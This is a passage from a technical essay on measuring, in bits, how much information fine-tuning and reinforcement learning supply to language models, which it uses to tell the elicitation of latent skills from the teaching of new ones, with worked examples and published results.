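The figure for the 817 examples assumes the same average length as the 1,000. Ye and colleagues limited sequences to 16,384 tokens, so the total would be at most 6.7 million bits at the same loss. The gains in the first two rows aren't directly comparable, although both runs began with the same model. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 randomly sampled attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues scored a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely next token.

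The calculation is slightly different for the 20 traces because Du and colleagues put them all in a single batch and trained on it for 50 steps. The starting model therefore scored every trace before any training, and the code length is that model's loss on the whole set. Training on one trace at a time in the first pass would probably give a lower total, because the model would have learned from the earlier traces before scoring the later ones.

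All four datasets count as small, but the largest contains about 65 times as many bits as the smallest. Even the 20 traces contain roughly 18 times as many bits as the 1,000 multiple-choice labels discussed earlier.

The 36,000 bits amount to 4,500 bytes, or less than two pages of plain text. A learner that knew no mathematics would need far more to solve competition problems, since it would have to learn algebra, geometry, number theory and a large stock of standard techniques. So Qwen2.5-32B must have had most of this knowledge already. But 36,000 bits is more than 20 times the length of the multiplication function in the previous section, so the traces could in principle have taught a short new procedure, such as a method for checking work and starting again after a mistake. Only an experiment can show whether traces like these do teach procedures. The two larger datasets, at around two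 million bits, have room for much more, so we can conclude less about them from the budget argument.

Prompting the base model with the 20 traces failed, but the model did much better after training on the same traces. So an evaluator who tries a prompt with a few examples and sees no improvement can't conclude that the model is far from the skill.

### The same traces in smaller models

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* also fine-tuned smaller models from the same family. The 29 traces either helped the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models slightly or made them worse. Du and colleagues got a similar result with their own traces. Their 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models did no better than the 72-billion-parameter comparison model, and sometimes did worse.

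Smaller models usually predict text less well, so the same traces probably contained more bits for them. If the 7-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.7 bits per token, the 29 traces would come to about 95,000 bits instead of 68,000. The smaller model would then have received more information than the large model but gained less from it, which is hard to explain if the traces contained everything needed for the skill.

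The small models learned something from the 29 traces, because their loss on held-out validation data improved. They became better at predicting text of this kind, but not much better at solving problems. Having more parameters to adjust doesn't fully explain the large model's advantage, since a version of LoRA that trained only 0.03% as many parameters also produced substantial gains in the 32-billion-parameter model.

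Model size doesn't fully explain the result either. Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its pre-training data had less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

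These comparisons are better evidence for elicitation than the number of examples is. They suggest that the newer 32-billion-parameter models already had something important that the others lacked. They don't show that the traces added nothing new, because a learner may need a lot of background before it can benefit from a short lesson.

### Bits in the choice of examples

In the story, the questions Bob receives add nothing to the bit count, but the budget argument has to include the information in their selection. One way is to score the question tokens as well. If Bob already has the pool from which Alice chose the questions, she can instead tell him which ones she picked, which usually takes far fewer bits.

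There are C(N, k) ways to choose k items from a pool of N, where C(N, k) is the binomial coefficient, so identifying one choice takes at most log₂ C(N, k) bits. For 817 items from a pool of 10 million, this is about 12,300 bits. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. The maximum is about 13,100 bits for a pool of 20 million and about 14,900 for a pool of 90 million, or 16 to 18 bits per problem. Both totals are less than 1% of the estimated total for the traces.

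The order of the examples can also carry information. A teacher who chooses the order of 1,000 examples could convey up to about 8,500 bits that way, but a random shuffle from an agreed seed conveys none.

An evaluator should not count the same choice twice. Du and colleagues generated 512 solutions to each problem and kept one, a choice that carries at most nine bits. The code length of the kept solution already includes those bits, because its full text identifies which solution it is. Likewise, an evaluator who scores the question tokens shouldn't add anything for the selection of questions.

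The count depends heavily on what Bob has. If he had QwQ-32B-Preview, the problems and the random seeds, he could regenerate all 512 solutions to each problem. Alice could then identify each of the 20 traces with nine bits, for a total of 180 bits instead of 36,000. But that total wouldn't measure well how close Qwen2.5-32B was to the skill, since most of the information would come from QwQ. To judge a model, the evaluator has to give Bob only that model. The 180 bits are relevant to how easily someone with access to a public reasoning model could bring out the skill.

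The actual information in a selection is probably well below the limit. Ye and colleagues removed problems that a weak model could solve in a few attempts, kept those that strong models often failed, and then sampled across different areas of mathematics. These rules could fit in a short program, although running it would require the other models. Recording the final sample may take many bits, but the student can't learn any mathematics from a random draw.

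The evidence that careful selection helps is mixed. Ye and colleagues compared three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Training on old AIME problems instead of easy ones raised the AIME 2024 score by about 16 points. Du and colleagues sorted their problems by difficulty and found little difference, with scores between 19.4% and 21.2%. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8% over four benchmarks when trained on a less carefully chosen dataset, compared with 61.6% when trained on the 817 examples.

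### Why the total is only a ceiling

Much of the code length may come from wording and accidental details unrelated to the skill. For example, a random ten-digit reference number in a trace takes about 33 bits. An unexpected arithmetic mistake also adds bits, and learning them may even be harmful.

Random labels are the extreme case. A large network can memorise them perfectly, but Blier and Ollivier prove that no code can be expected to send them in appreciably fewer bits than a plain list. If the 60,000 MNIST labels were random, sending them would take about 199,000 bits, and a network trained on them would learn nothing that helped it label new images.

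Experiments by Du and colleagues show how much of a real trace can be irrelevant. They trained one model on 50 traces with correct final answers and another on 50 with wrong ones. The first scored 19.3% and the second 21.2%, so the useful part can't have been the answers. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" left the score at 18.7%. Using traces of about 7,900 tokens instead of 2,400 raised the score only from 19.7% to 22.3%.

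They also asked experienced competition mathematicians to write detailed solutions to the same 50 problems. The four versions of these solutions averaged between 2,700 and 3,200 tokens, and the models trained on them scored only 3.9% to 5.5%. Human writing is usually harder for a model to predict than another model's output, so these solutions may well have contained more bits than the QwQ traces. Du and colleagues suspect that the variety of styles among the writers was part of the problem, in which case many of the bits described how different people write.

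A larger set of machine-written solutions did little better. Du and colleagues generated 4,953 of them with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long exploratory traces. The solutions totaled about 6 million tokens, 35 times as many as the 50 QwQ traces, but the model trained on them scored only 11.5%. The larger set probably contains much less than 35 times as many bits as the QwQ traces, because a model tends to assign high probability to the output of a closely related model. An evaluator would need to measure the loss to check this.

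A high code length is therefore a poor guide to an example's value. Information gain, which is how much an example narrows down what the model's weights should be, is a better one. One selection method estimates it from the curvature of the model's log-likelihood, meaning how sharply the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights, and considers only the last layer to reduce computation. For a fixed number of training examples, it picks the set with the largest estimated gain, and it has performed well on several problems. This is further evidence that examples in the same dataset can differ greatly in how much a model learns from them.

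Finding a smaller dataset that works as well lowers the ceiling, as the short program did for GSM8K. The 59,000 traces in the full *s1* pool average about 3,600 tokens each, which gives roughly 106 million bits at half a bit per token. Training on the selected 1,000 traces, which come to 2.4 million bits, produced nearly the same AIME score, so at least 97% of the bits in the full pool were unnecessary for that result. For any one dataset, subtracting the bits that remain unpredictable after training removes much of the wording and noise from the count.

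## Measure how much the model absorbed

Excess description length (EDL) is the prequential code length minus what the same number of fresh examples would cost under the final model. Donoway and colleagues define it as

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out examples of the same kind.

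Suppose a model trains on eight examples, and its losses on them, each measured just before the model updates on that example, are 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2 bits, for a total of 40. After training, the loss on a fresh example is 2 bits, so eight of them would total 16. EDL is 40 − 16 = 24 bits. Adding up how far each loss exceeds 2 bits gives the same figure, since 10 + 7 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 24. On a graph of the loss during the first pass, EDL is the area between the curve and the final test loss.

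The same subtraction can greatly reduce the bit count for a large dataset. The traces in *s1* contain 4.7 million tokens, or about 2.35 million bits at the earlier estimate of half a bit per token. If the fine-tuned model's loss on fresh traces were 0.45 bits per token, EDL would be 4.7 million × 0.05, or 235,000 bits, a tenth of the total. The 0.45 is an assumption, and an error of 0.01 bits per token in the test loss would change EDL by 47,000 bits, or a fifth, so the evaluator needs a large test set.

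Later passes over the data don't affect the first term, but they can lower the test loss. If further training lowered the test loss from 2 bits per example to 1.5 in the eight-example run, EDL would rise to 40 − 12 = 28 bits.

EDL is also low when a model fails to learn. If each of the eight examples takes 12 bits to encode during training, and fresh examples still take 12 bits each afterward, EDL is 96 − 96 = 0. EDL would also be zero for a model that had nothing to learn from the examples. An evaluator therefore has to look at EDL together with the improvement in the task score. Low EDL suggests elicitation if the score improved a lot, but is uninformative if the score didn't improve.

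### Random labels

Suppose someone assigns the answers to 1,000 four-option questions at random. A model that gives each option equal probability has a first-pass loss of 2,000 bits. Training can't help it predict new random answers, so its loss on another 1,000 questions is also 2,000 bits, and EDL is zero.

Random labels give an EDL near zero only if the model keeps guessing evenly on new questions. Donoway and colleagues conclude that EDL stays near zero however long the training lasts, but after many passes a model may memorise the training labels and also become confident about questions it hasn't seen. If its loss on fresh labels rises to 3 bits, EDL is 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000 bits. EDL can also be positive if the model starts with a strong preference for option C, because it can learn from random labels to spread its guesses, which lowers its test loss.

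Random labels are still a useful control. The evaluator can shuffle the answers among the questions, repeat the training and compute EDL again. Shuffling destroys the link between question and answer, so any EDL above zero comes from things like the format and the frequency of each answer.

Finzi and colleagues use nearly the same subtraction to estimate how much structure a model has extracted from data, but they subtract the final model's loss on the training examples. The two versions give similar results after a single pass over plenty of data but can differ greatly after many passes over a small dataset. A model that had memorised 1,000 random labels would have almost no loss on them, so the version with training examples would count nearly 2,000 bits as absorbed. EDL excludes memorised labels because it uses the loss on fresh examples.

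### Surplus description length

EDL adapts surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney, Song and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020). They wanted to compare representations, which are different ways of turning the same inputs into numbers for a predictor to use. They choose a target loss and measure how hard it is to learn a predictor that reaches it. SDL measures this difficulty in bits, and their simpler companion measure counts the examples needed. With a target of 4 bits, the eight-example run would need three examples, if its losses are typical. This approach suits evaluators, who usually want to know what it takes to reach a certain level of skill.

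Donoway and colleagues write SDL as the prequential code length minus n × L*, where L* is the lowest expected loss the model could reach with any values of its parameters. If L* were 1 bit in the eight-example run, SDL would be 40 − 8 = 32 bits. But nobody knows L* for a language model on a realistic task, and estimating it well would take a practically unlimited supply of examples. EDL replaces L* with the loss the final model achieved, so computing EDL takes only a training log and a test set.

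Since the achieved loss can't be lower than the best possible loss, EDL is never greater than SDL. The difference is n × (L_test − L*), or 8 bits here. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference per example shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, if training eventually reaches the best loss. The total difference can still grow. For example, if the final loss is always 1/√n bits above the best one, the total difference is √n bits, or 100 bits for 10,000 examples.

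### When EDL can be negative

Before the model trains on an example, its expected loss on that example equals its expected test loss. So the expected EDL is the sum, over all the training examples, of the expected test loss just before training on each example minus the expected final test loss. If no update raises the test loss on average, none of these differences is negative, so the expected EDL isn't negative either.

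Donoway and colleagues call training that meets this condition population-monotonic. Gradient descent on a smooth loss meets it if the learning rate is small enough. Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, helps prevent violations. A high learning rate can make the loss oscillate, and memorisation can make it rise. If overtraining left the model in the eight-example run with a test loss of 6 bits, EDL would be 40 − (8 × 6) = −8 bits.

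A single run can also give a slightly negative value by chance. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting an uncertainty range, which an evaluator can estimate by shuffling the examples and repeating the run. A large negative value usually means the model overfitted or the test examples differ in kind from the training examples.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on EDL. If training never raises the expected test loss, the average loss during the first pass can't be above the starting loss, so the expected EDL is at most n times the total fall in test loss. In the eight-example run, this limit is 8 × (12 − 2) = 80 bits. EDL in that run is 3 bits per example while the loss improves by 10, which contradicts Donoway and colleagues' description of EDL as an upper bound on the improvement in expected loss. An evaluator without a training log can still calculate the limit from the test losses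 before and after training.

### Rare cases, many concepts and format

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show what affects EDL. In one, a rule applies to only a fraction π of the examples. If learning the rule saves Δ bits on each of those, the average loss falls by πΔ bits. Suppose 2% of the questions in a chemistry dataset concern one dangerous synthesis, and fine-tuning saves 10 bits on each of them. The average loss falls by only 0.2 bits, so EDL for the whole dataset can be low even when one narrow skill has changed a lot. An evaluator worried about the synthesis should calculate EDL on questions about it.

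Another toy model covers skills that consist of many separate pieces. A task has K concepts, each example tests one of them at random, and the model learns a concept completely from one example. An example costs Δ bits more when its concept is new. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws random coupons until they have a complete set. After n examples, the model has yet to meet a fraction of about e^(−n/K) of the concepts. Meeting new concepts has added about KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) bits to the first-pass total, while the concepts it hasn't met would add nΔe^(−n/K) bits to the cost of n fresh examples. Subtracting the second from the first gives

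EDL = KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts worth 5 bits each, there are 500 bits to learn:

| Examples | Concepts met | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 39% | 45 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 132 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 180 | 83% | 269 bits | 1.49 bits |
| 500 | 99% | 480 bits | 0.96 bits |
| 1,000 | nearly all | 500 bits | 0.50 bits |

EDL per example rises at first because each example adds only the amount by which its code length exceeds the final loss, and the final loss stays high until the model has seen most of the concepts. EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls as further examples repeat what the model has already learned.

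Donoway and colleagues conclude from this model that EDL accelerates near K ln K examples, roughly the number needed to meet every concept, which is about 460 here. Their own formula, however, shows total EDL growing fastest at about 100 examples, when the model has met 63% of the concepts. An evaluator whose smallest dataset had 500 examples would therefore see EDL per example only fall as the datasets grew, even though the model had learned all 100 concepts from nothing.

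Format can cause a similar mistake with small datasets. Suppose the words that introduce each answer take 20 bits to encode at first and 4 fewer after each example, so the model has learned the format after five. The answer takes 4 bits at first, and this falls steadily to zero over 2,000 examples. Over all 2,000, the format contributes 60 bits to EDL and the skill about 4,000. EDL per example is 6 bits with 10 examples, 0.5 bits with 250 and 2 bits with 2,000. An evaluator who stopped at 250 examples would have seen EDL per example only fall, when the loss on the answers had dropped by just an eighth.

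Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or first teaching the format with instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Scoring only the answer works for short labels but not for traces. The working in a trace usually determines the answer, so the answer takes almost no bits to encode once the model has read the working. Most of the skill lies in producing the working. For traces, the evaluator could first fine-tune the model on traces of the same style for problems it can already solve.

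Without such a step, EDL on traces includes every predictable habit of the writer. Subtracting the test loss removes the bits for a random reference number, because the number stays unpredictable, but it doesn't remove the bits for learning an opening phrase that appears in every trace. The small models trained on 29 reasoning traces may well have had a positive EDL, since their loss on held-out traces improved. But they became little or no better at solving problems.

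### EDL in real models

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues preview the experiments in their theory paper, where they report using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a dataset of simple children's stories.

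When a model already had the skill in latent form, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew. When the model lacked the skill, EDL per token rose before it fell. Two invented runs show how these patterns arise. In the first run, the examples cost 12 and 3 bits and then 2 bits each, because one example is enough to show the model nearly all it needs. The second is the eight-example run from the start of this section. The table gives EDL per example for training sets of different sizes, with one pass over each:

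| Examples | One example nearly suffices | The model learns gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 2 | 5.5 bits | 4.5 bits |
| 3 | 3.7 bits | 5.0 bits |
| 5 | 2.2 bits | 4.8 bits |
| 8 | 1.4 bits | 3.0 bits |

With one pass, EDL per example falls from one example to two only if the first example reduces the loss by more than twice as much as the second. So if EDL per example falls steadily from the smallest dataset onward, this suggests that the model did most of its learning almost at once. That is good evidence for elicitation when the smallest dataset has a handful of examples, but much weaker when it has thousands, because EDL per example could have risen and started falling at smaller sizes.

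*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less total information than teaching to reach comparable performance. When the experimenters shuffled the labels as a control, EDL fell to nearly zero, so the positive values are unlikely to have come merely from the training effort or from learning the format.

The best evidence comes from the pre-teaching experiment, in which the model needed about 10 to 100 times less information for the target task after it had learned a component skill. Donoway and colleagues report that this preparation changed the target task's pattern from teaching to elicitation. Because the task stayed the same, the change is probably due to the model's new knowledge, whereas a difference between two tasks could arise because one is harder for gradient descent. The pre-teaching also required information, so the training as a whole may not have needed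 any less.

### Bits per trainable parameter

Dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters gives the bits absorbed per parameter. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA starts to do significantly worse than ordinary fine-tuning once this ratio passes a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For a LoRA adapter (the small set of added parameters) with a million parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

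LoRA may fall behind because the adapter is full. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much an adapter can hold by training it on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by storing them. Their LoRA adapters on a small model stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. The teaching threshold of more than 1 bit is close enough to that range that storage is a plausible limit.

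The elicitation threshold is at most 5% of that capacity, so a shortage of space is an unlikely explanation, unless the adapter also stored memorised details that EDL doesn't count. Perhaps eliciting a skill requires changes that a very small adapter can't make, however few bits they take to describe. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for the thresholds and their exact values are open questions. Until someone explains the thresholds, an evaluator should treat them as supporting evidence at most.

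A typical LoRA run would fall far below these thresholds. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning while training 3% to 13% of the parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 3% is 240 million parameters, so even at 0.01 bits per parameter the threshold would be 2.4 million bits. To use the thresholds, an evaluator would have to repeat the run with smaller and smaller adapters until performance dropped, then calculate EDL per parameter at that point.

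*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes a related approach that doesn't require EDL. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the share of the performance gap that fine-tuning closes as the number of trained parameters increases. The paper suggests that this relationship could be used to tell elicitation from teaching.

### How the training settings change EDL

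EDL depends on how the model learned as well as on what it learned. Suppose the eight-example run uses a lower learning rate, so the examples take 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits to encode on the first pass, for a total of 68. Further passes bring the model to the same final state as before. Or suppose the evaluator puts all eight examples in a single batch, so the starting model scores them all. If each takes 12 bits, the first pass totals 96 bits.

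| Training | First-pass total | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 40 bits | 2 bits | 24 bits |
| Lower learning rate, more passes | 68 bits | 2 bits | 52 bits |
| One batch, more passes | 96 bits | 2 bits | 80 bits |

The data and the final model are the same in all three runs, but the highest EDL is more than three times the lowest. Donoway and colleagues show the same effect in a linear regression, where reducing the learning rate to a tenth of its original value eventually leads to the same solution but with a higher EDL. But a low learning rate can instead reduce EDL if training ends after one pass, because a model that has barely changed has absorbed almost nothing.

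The finding that teaching needs more bits could partly mean that gradient descent learned more slowly. Donoway and colleagues reply that the measure should depend on the training algorithm, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. They advise holding the algorithm fixed when comparing models or tasks.

That advice prevents comparisons like the one in the table, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose two models train with identical settings and have the same test loss at the start and at the end. Their loss curves have the same shape, but the loss levels off after 100 examples in model A and after 1,000 in model B, so B's EDL is about ten times as large. B may have lacked structure that A had, or it may have had the skill all along but needed a learning rate ten times higher than the one that suited A.

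Slow learning belongs in the measurement if the evaluator wants to know how much data someone would need with ordinary training methods, but it is a confounder when judging whether the skill was latent. The pre-teaching experiment helps only partly. It shows that missing knowledge raises EDL, but an evaluator who sees a high EDL also needs to rule out other causes.

The evaluator can at least test for slow learning by repeating the run with several learning rates and batch sizes. Among the runs that reach the same final test loss, the one with the lowest EDL is the fairest measure. Without the condition on final loss, the lowest EDL would belong to a run that learned nothing. Finzi and colleagues similarly tune the learning rate and other settings to find the shortest combined description of the model and the data. If B's EDL falls to A's level at a higher learning rate, the original difference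 was in learning speed. If it stays ten times as high as A's after a thorough search, B probably lacked something, although a better training method might still close the gap.

### A stricter count

Even with well-chosen settings, EDL probably overstates how much a model absorbed. Each example adds the whole gap between the current loss and the final loss to the total, although one update closes only a small part of that gap. When a model needs hundreds of examples to learn one rule, the total counts much the same gap hundreds of times. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of prequential coding in *Requential Coding* and call the version of the subtraction that uses training examples a non-rigorous heuristic.

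Finzi and colleagues object to the subtraction because the result doesn't correspond to any message. Alice can send Bob the traces in 40 bits, and he can use them to rebuild the fine-tuned model, but there is no known way to send him the model alone in 24 bits. They add that both terms are upper bounds on the true description lengths, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything. The same problem applies to EDL, even though Donoway and colleagues call it a valid description length. An evaluator should therefore use the full prequential code length, not EDL, as B in the budget argument.

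Qiu and colleagues offer a replacement that does correspond to a message. Alice and Bob share a starting model, as before, and Alice also has a second model that trains on the real data and stays slightly ahead. At each step:

1. Alice and Bob use the shared model and the same random numbers to define an identical numbered list of possible training samples.
2. Alice picks one, using a rule that makes her choices follow the second model's probabilities.
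3. She sends Bob its number, and both train the shared model on that sample.

When the two models agree, almost any sample will do and the number takes very few bits. It takes more bits the more they disagree, about as many as the extra bits needed to encode the second model's samples with the shared model's predictions. Wording that neither model can predict doesn't add bits, because Alice doesn't need to send any particular text.

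Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with 100 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. The new code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code, and its totals were also well below those from the subtraction heuristic. Finzi and colleagues found that the heuristic typically gives a figure several times higher than the new code does, but that the two measures correlate well, particularly across similar datasets. So EDL is probably better for comparing similar runs than for measuring the absolute amount a model learned.

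The new code, however, describes a model that has learned to imitate the second model, which may differ a little from the model the evaluator wants to judge. Calculating the code's length also takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The method should also work for fine-tuning, because the shared starting model could be a pre-trained one, but these experiments don't show whether it separates elicitation from teaching.

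EDL also requires a target output for every example, so that the training log contains the target's code length. Reinforcement learning provides only a reward, so there is no target to encode. Donoway and colleagues restrict their theory to SFT for now, and say that extending it to reinforcement learning and to training on human preferences will take further work.

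## Count the bits in a reinforcement learning run

In RL, most of the new information comes from the rewards. To count it, suppose Alice has the checker that scores attempts, and Bob has the starting model, the prompts, the training settings and the random seed. Bob can generate exactly the same first batch of attempts as Alice would, so she only has to send him the rewards. He uses them to update the model and generate the next batch, and they repeat this until he has the trained model. B, the number of bits supplied, is the code length of all the rewards.

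Most RL on language models uses policy gradients. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each fail has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

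### How much a pass or a fail conveys

If attempts pass with probability p, a pass takes −log₂ p bits to encode and a fail takes −log₂(1 − p). The average is the entropy of the pass rate:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

SFT on the same problem would supply the correct answer instead. If only one answer is correct and the model gives it with probability p, that answer takes −log₂ p bits every time.

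| Pass rate | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Average bits per reward | Bits in the correct answer (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.000014 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per episode on average, and far less when passes are rare. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success conveys about 10 bits, as much as the correct answer would, but the model needs a thousand attempts on average to get one.

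The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested this on small networks that had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. With supervised training, the network needed two episodes for any N. With a pass-or-fail reward, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. A number between 1 and 500 takes nine bits, which the network could learn in nine episodes if each reward conveyed one bit. The reward for a blind guess among 500 numbers conveys only about 0.02 bits, and 599 episodes is close to what repeated blind guessing would take.

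Rare passes also make learning erratic. Thinking Machines point out that a model that never earns a reward learns nothing, because every advantage is zero. At a pass rate of 0.1%, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts contain no pass and contribute nothing. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same computation, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 needs about three times that much to reach 1%, and the rewards are nearly uninformative the whole way.

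Developers rely on pre-training to raise the pass rate to a usable level before RL begins. So even before counting bits, an evaluator can infer that if an RL run worked, the model could probably already do the task sometimes. But a run can also start with easy problems, and learning to solve those can raise the pass rate on harder ones from one in a million to one in ten. Every stage then starts at a usable pass rate, even though the model could almost never do the final task when the run began.

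### Estimates for whole runs

The 10,000-problem run by Thinking Machines had 320,000 episodes, which provide 320,000 bits if each episode conveys a full bit. Thinking Machines makes the same estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which gives 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits.

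They also derive the limit from the training update itself. Let S be the change in the weights that would make an attempt's text more likely. The update G is S multiplied by the advantage, Adv. Given the history of the run, S depends on what the model happened to write and not on the unknown reward function R. So everything the update reveals about R comes from the advantage:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

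If the advantage can take k values, each attempt provides at most log₂ k bits, however large the model is. A group of 32 attempts provides at most 32 bits, or an average of one per attempt, because all 32 advantages are calculated from the same 32 passes and fails. This limit is lower than the roughly six bits per attempt that log₂ k gives for the 63 values the advantage can take.

Thinking Machines used the estimate to predict that a very small adapter would be enough for RL. The rank of a LoRA adapter is the number of columns in B, and the minimum is 1. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits in their run. When they trained the base model on two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They chose Llama because the Qwen models' pre-training data had already improved their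 math, which makes it harder to see what RL adds. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems, LoRA adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace, and both methods led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

These results fit the estimate, but a small adapter might be enough for other reasons. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 79.3% after RL with a rank-1 adapter, 73.1% with rank 64 and only 4.7% with rank 128. These scores come from a single random seed, but the low score at rank 128 can't be due to a lack of capacity, since that adapter was the largest of the three. The rank at which performance changes therefore isn't a direct measure of information.

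*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested the explanation more directly. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with one reward per attempt, one per reasoning step or one per token. If the number of bits determined the rank required, per-token rewards should have needed a higher rank. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning with all three kinds of reward, and Gernitis concludes that the adapter size required depends on how training proceeds, not on the amount of information. The runs were probably too short to support that conclusion. Each had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so at about one bit per token, per-token rewards would have supplied under 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters and, at about two bits per parameter, could hold about two million bits, so even the information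 from per-token rewards would have roughly fitted.

RL also provides far less information per token than pre-training. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a reward, so they get less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about three in pre-training. On long agent tasks, an episode may run to a million tokens. The essay concludes that switching from pre-training to RL cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and suggests that RL may therefore produce narrower skills. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less under either method. The rate per token is useful for judging training efficiency, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a run taught a skill needs the total number of bits.

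### The answer key sets a tighter limit

The entropy of the pass rate, H(p), can exceed the information in the answer. At a pass rate of 90%, a reward averages 0.47 bits, while the correct answer takes only 0.15. Rewards can't convey more about an answer than the answer does. H(p) can be larger because it measures how surprising a reward is to someone who hasn't read the attempt, and Bob has read it. If he already knows that the answer is 7, he learns nothing from the reward for an attempt that ends in 7.

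Suppose Bob has no idea which of four options is correct and tries them in turn. His guess of A has a one-in-four chance of passing, so its reward conveys 0.81 bits on average. If it fails, B has a one-in-three chance and its reward conveys 0.92 bits. If that fails too, C has an even chance and its reward conveys one bit. Weighted by how often Bob gets that far, the total is

0.81 + (3/4 × 0.92) + (1/2 × 1) = 2 bits

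This is exactly the information in one label with four equally likely values. A million further attempts at the question would add nothing.

The same reasoning applies to any run in which the checker compares final answers with an answer key K. Alice can send Bob the key at the start instead of sending the rewards one by one. He can then score every attempt himself, in every pass through the problems. So for any number of episodes,

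I(all rewards; K | prompts) ≤ H(K | prompts)

An evaluator can estimate the length of the key by sampling the starting model many times on each problem and finding the fraction p of attempts that end in the recorded answer. That answer takes −log₂ p bits. If no attempt gives that answer, the evaluator can count the bits needed to write it out.

Suppose an invented run has 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each. The starting model gives the right answer to 4,000 of the problems half the time, so those answers take one bit each. It gives the right answer to another 4,000 a tenth of the time, so those take 3.3 bits each. The other 2,000 are never solved during the run, so Alice only has to tell Bob which problems they are, which takes about 7,200 bits. The total is about 24,500 bits, less than a tenth of the 320,000 from counting one bit per episode.

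The limit makes less difference for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The run could have used up to 332,800 different questions, so at ten bits per answer, the answer key could contain up to 3.3 million bits, or fewer if any questions were repeated.

The limit is useful only when the key is short. If the rewards come from human raters or from a large neural network that judges the attempts, there may be no short key to send, and the evaluator has to go back to counting rewards. If the checker runs a program against tests, the tests are the key. If the checker is a few simple rules, as in self-play, the key is tiny, and the evaluator must also consider the computation.

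### One problem and two million attempts

The answer-key limit matters most when a run repeats very few problems. In the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model trained on the problem discussed earlier got its best MATH500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. A limit of one bit per attempt would allow about 1.9 million bits, more than the estimate for the 10,000-problem run.

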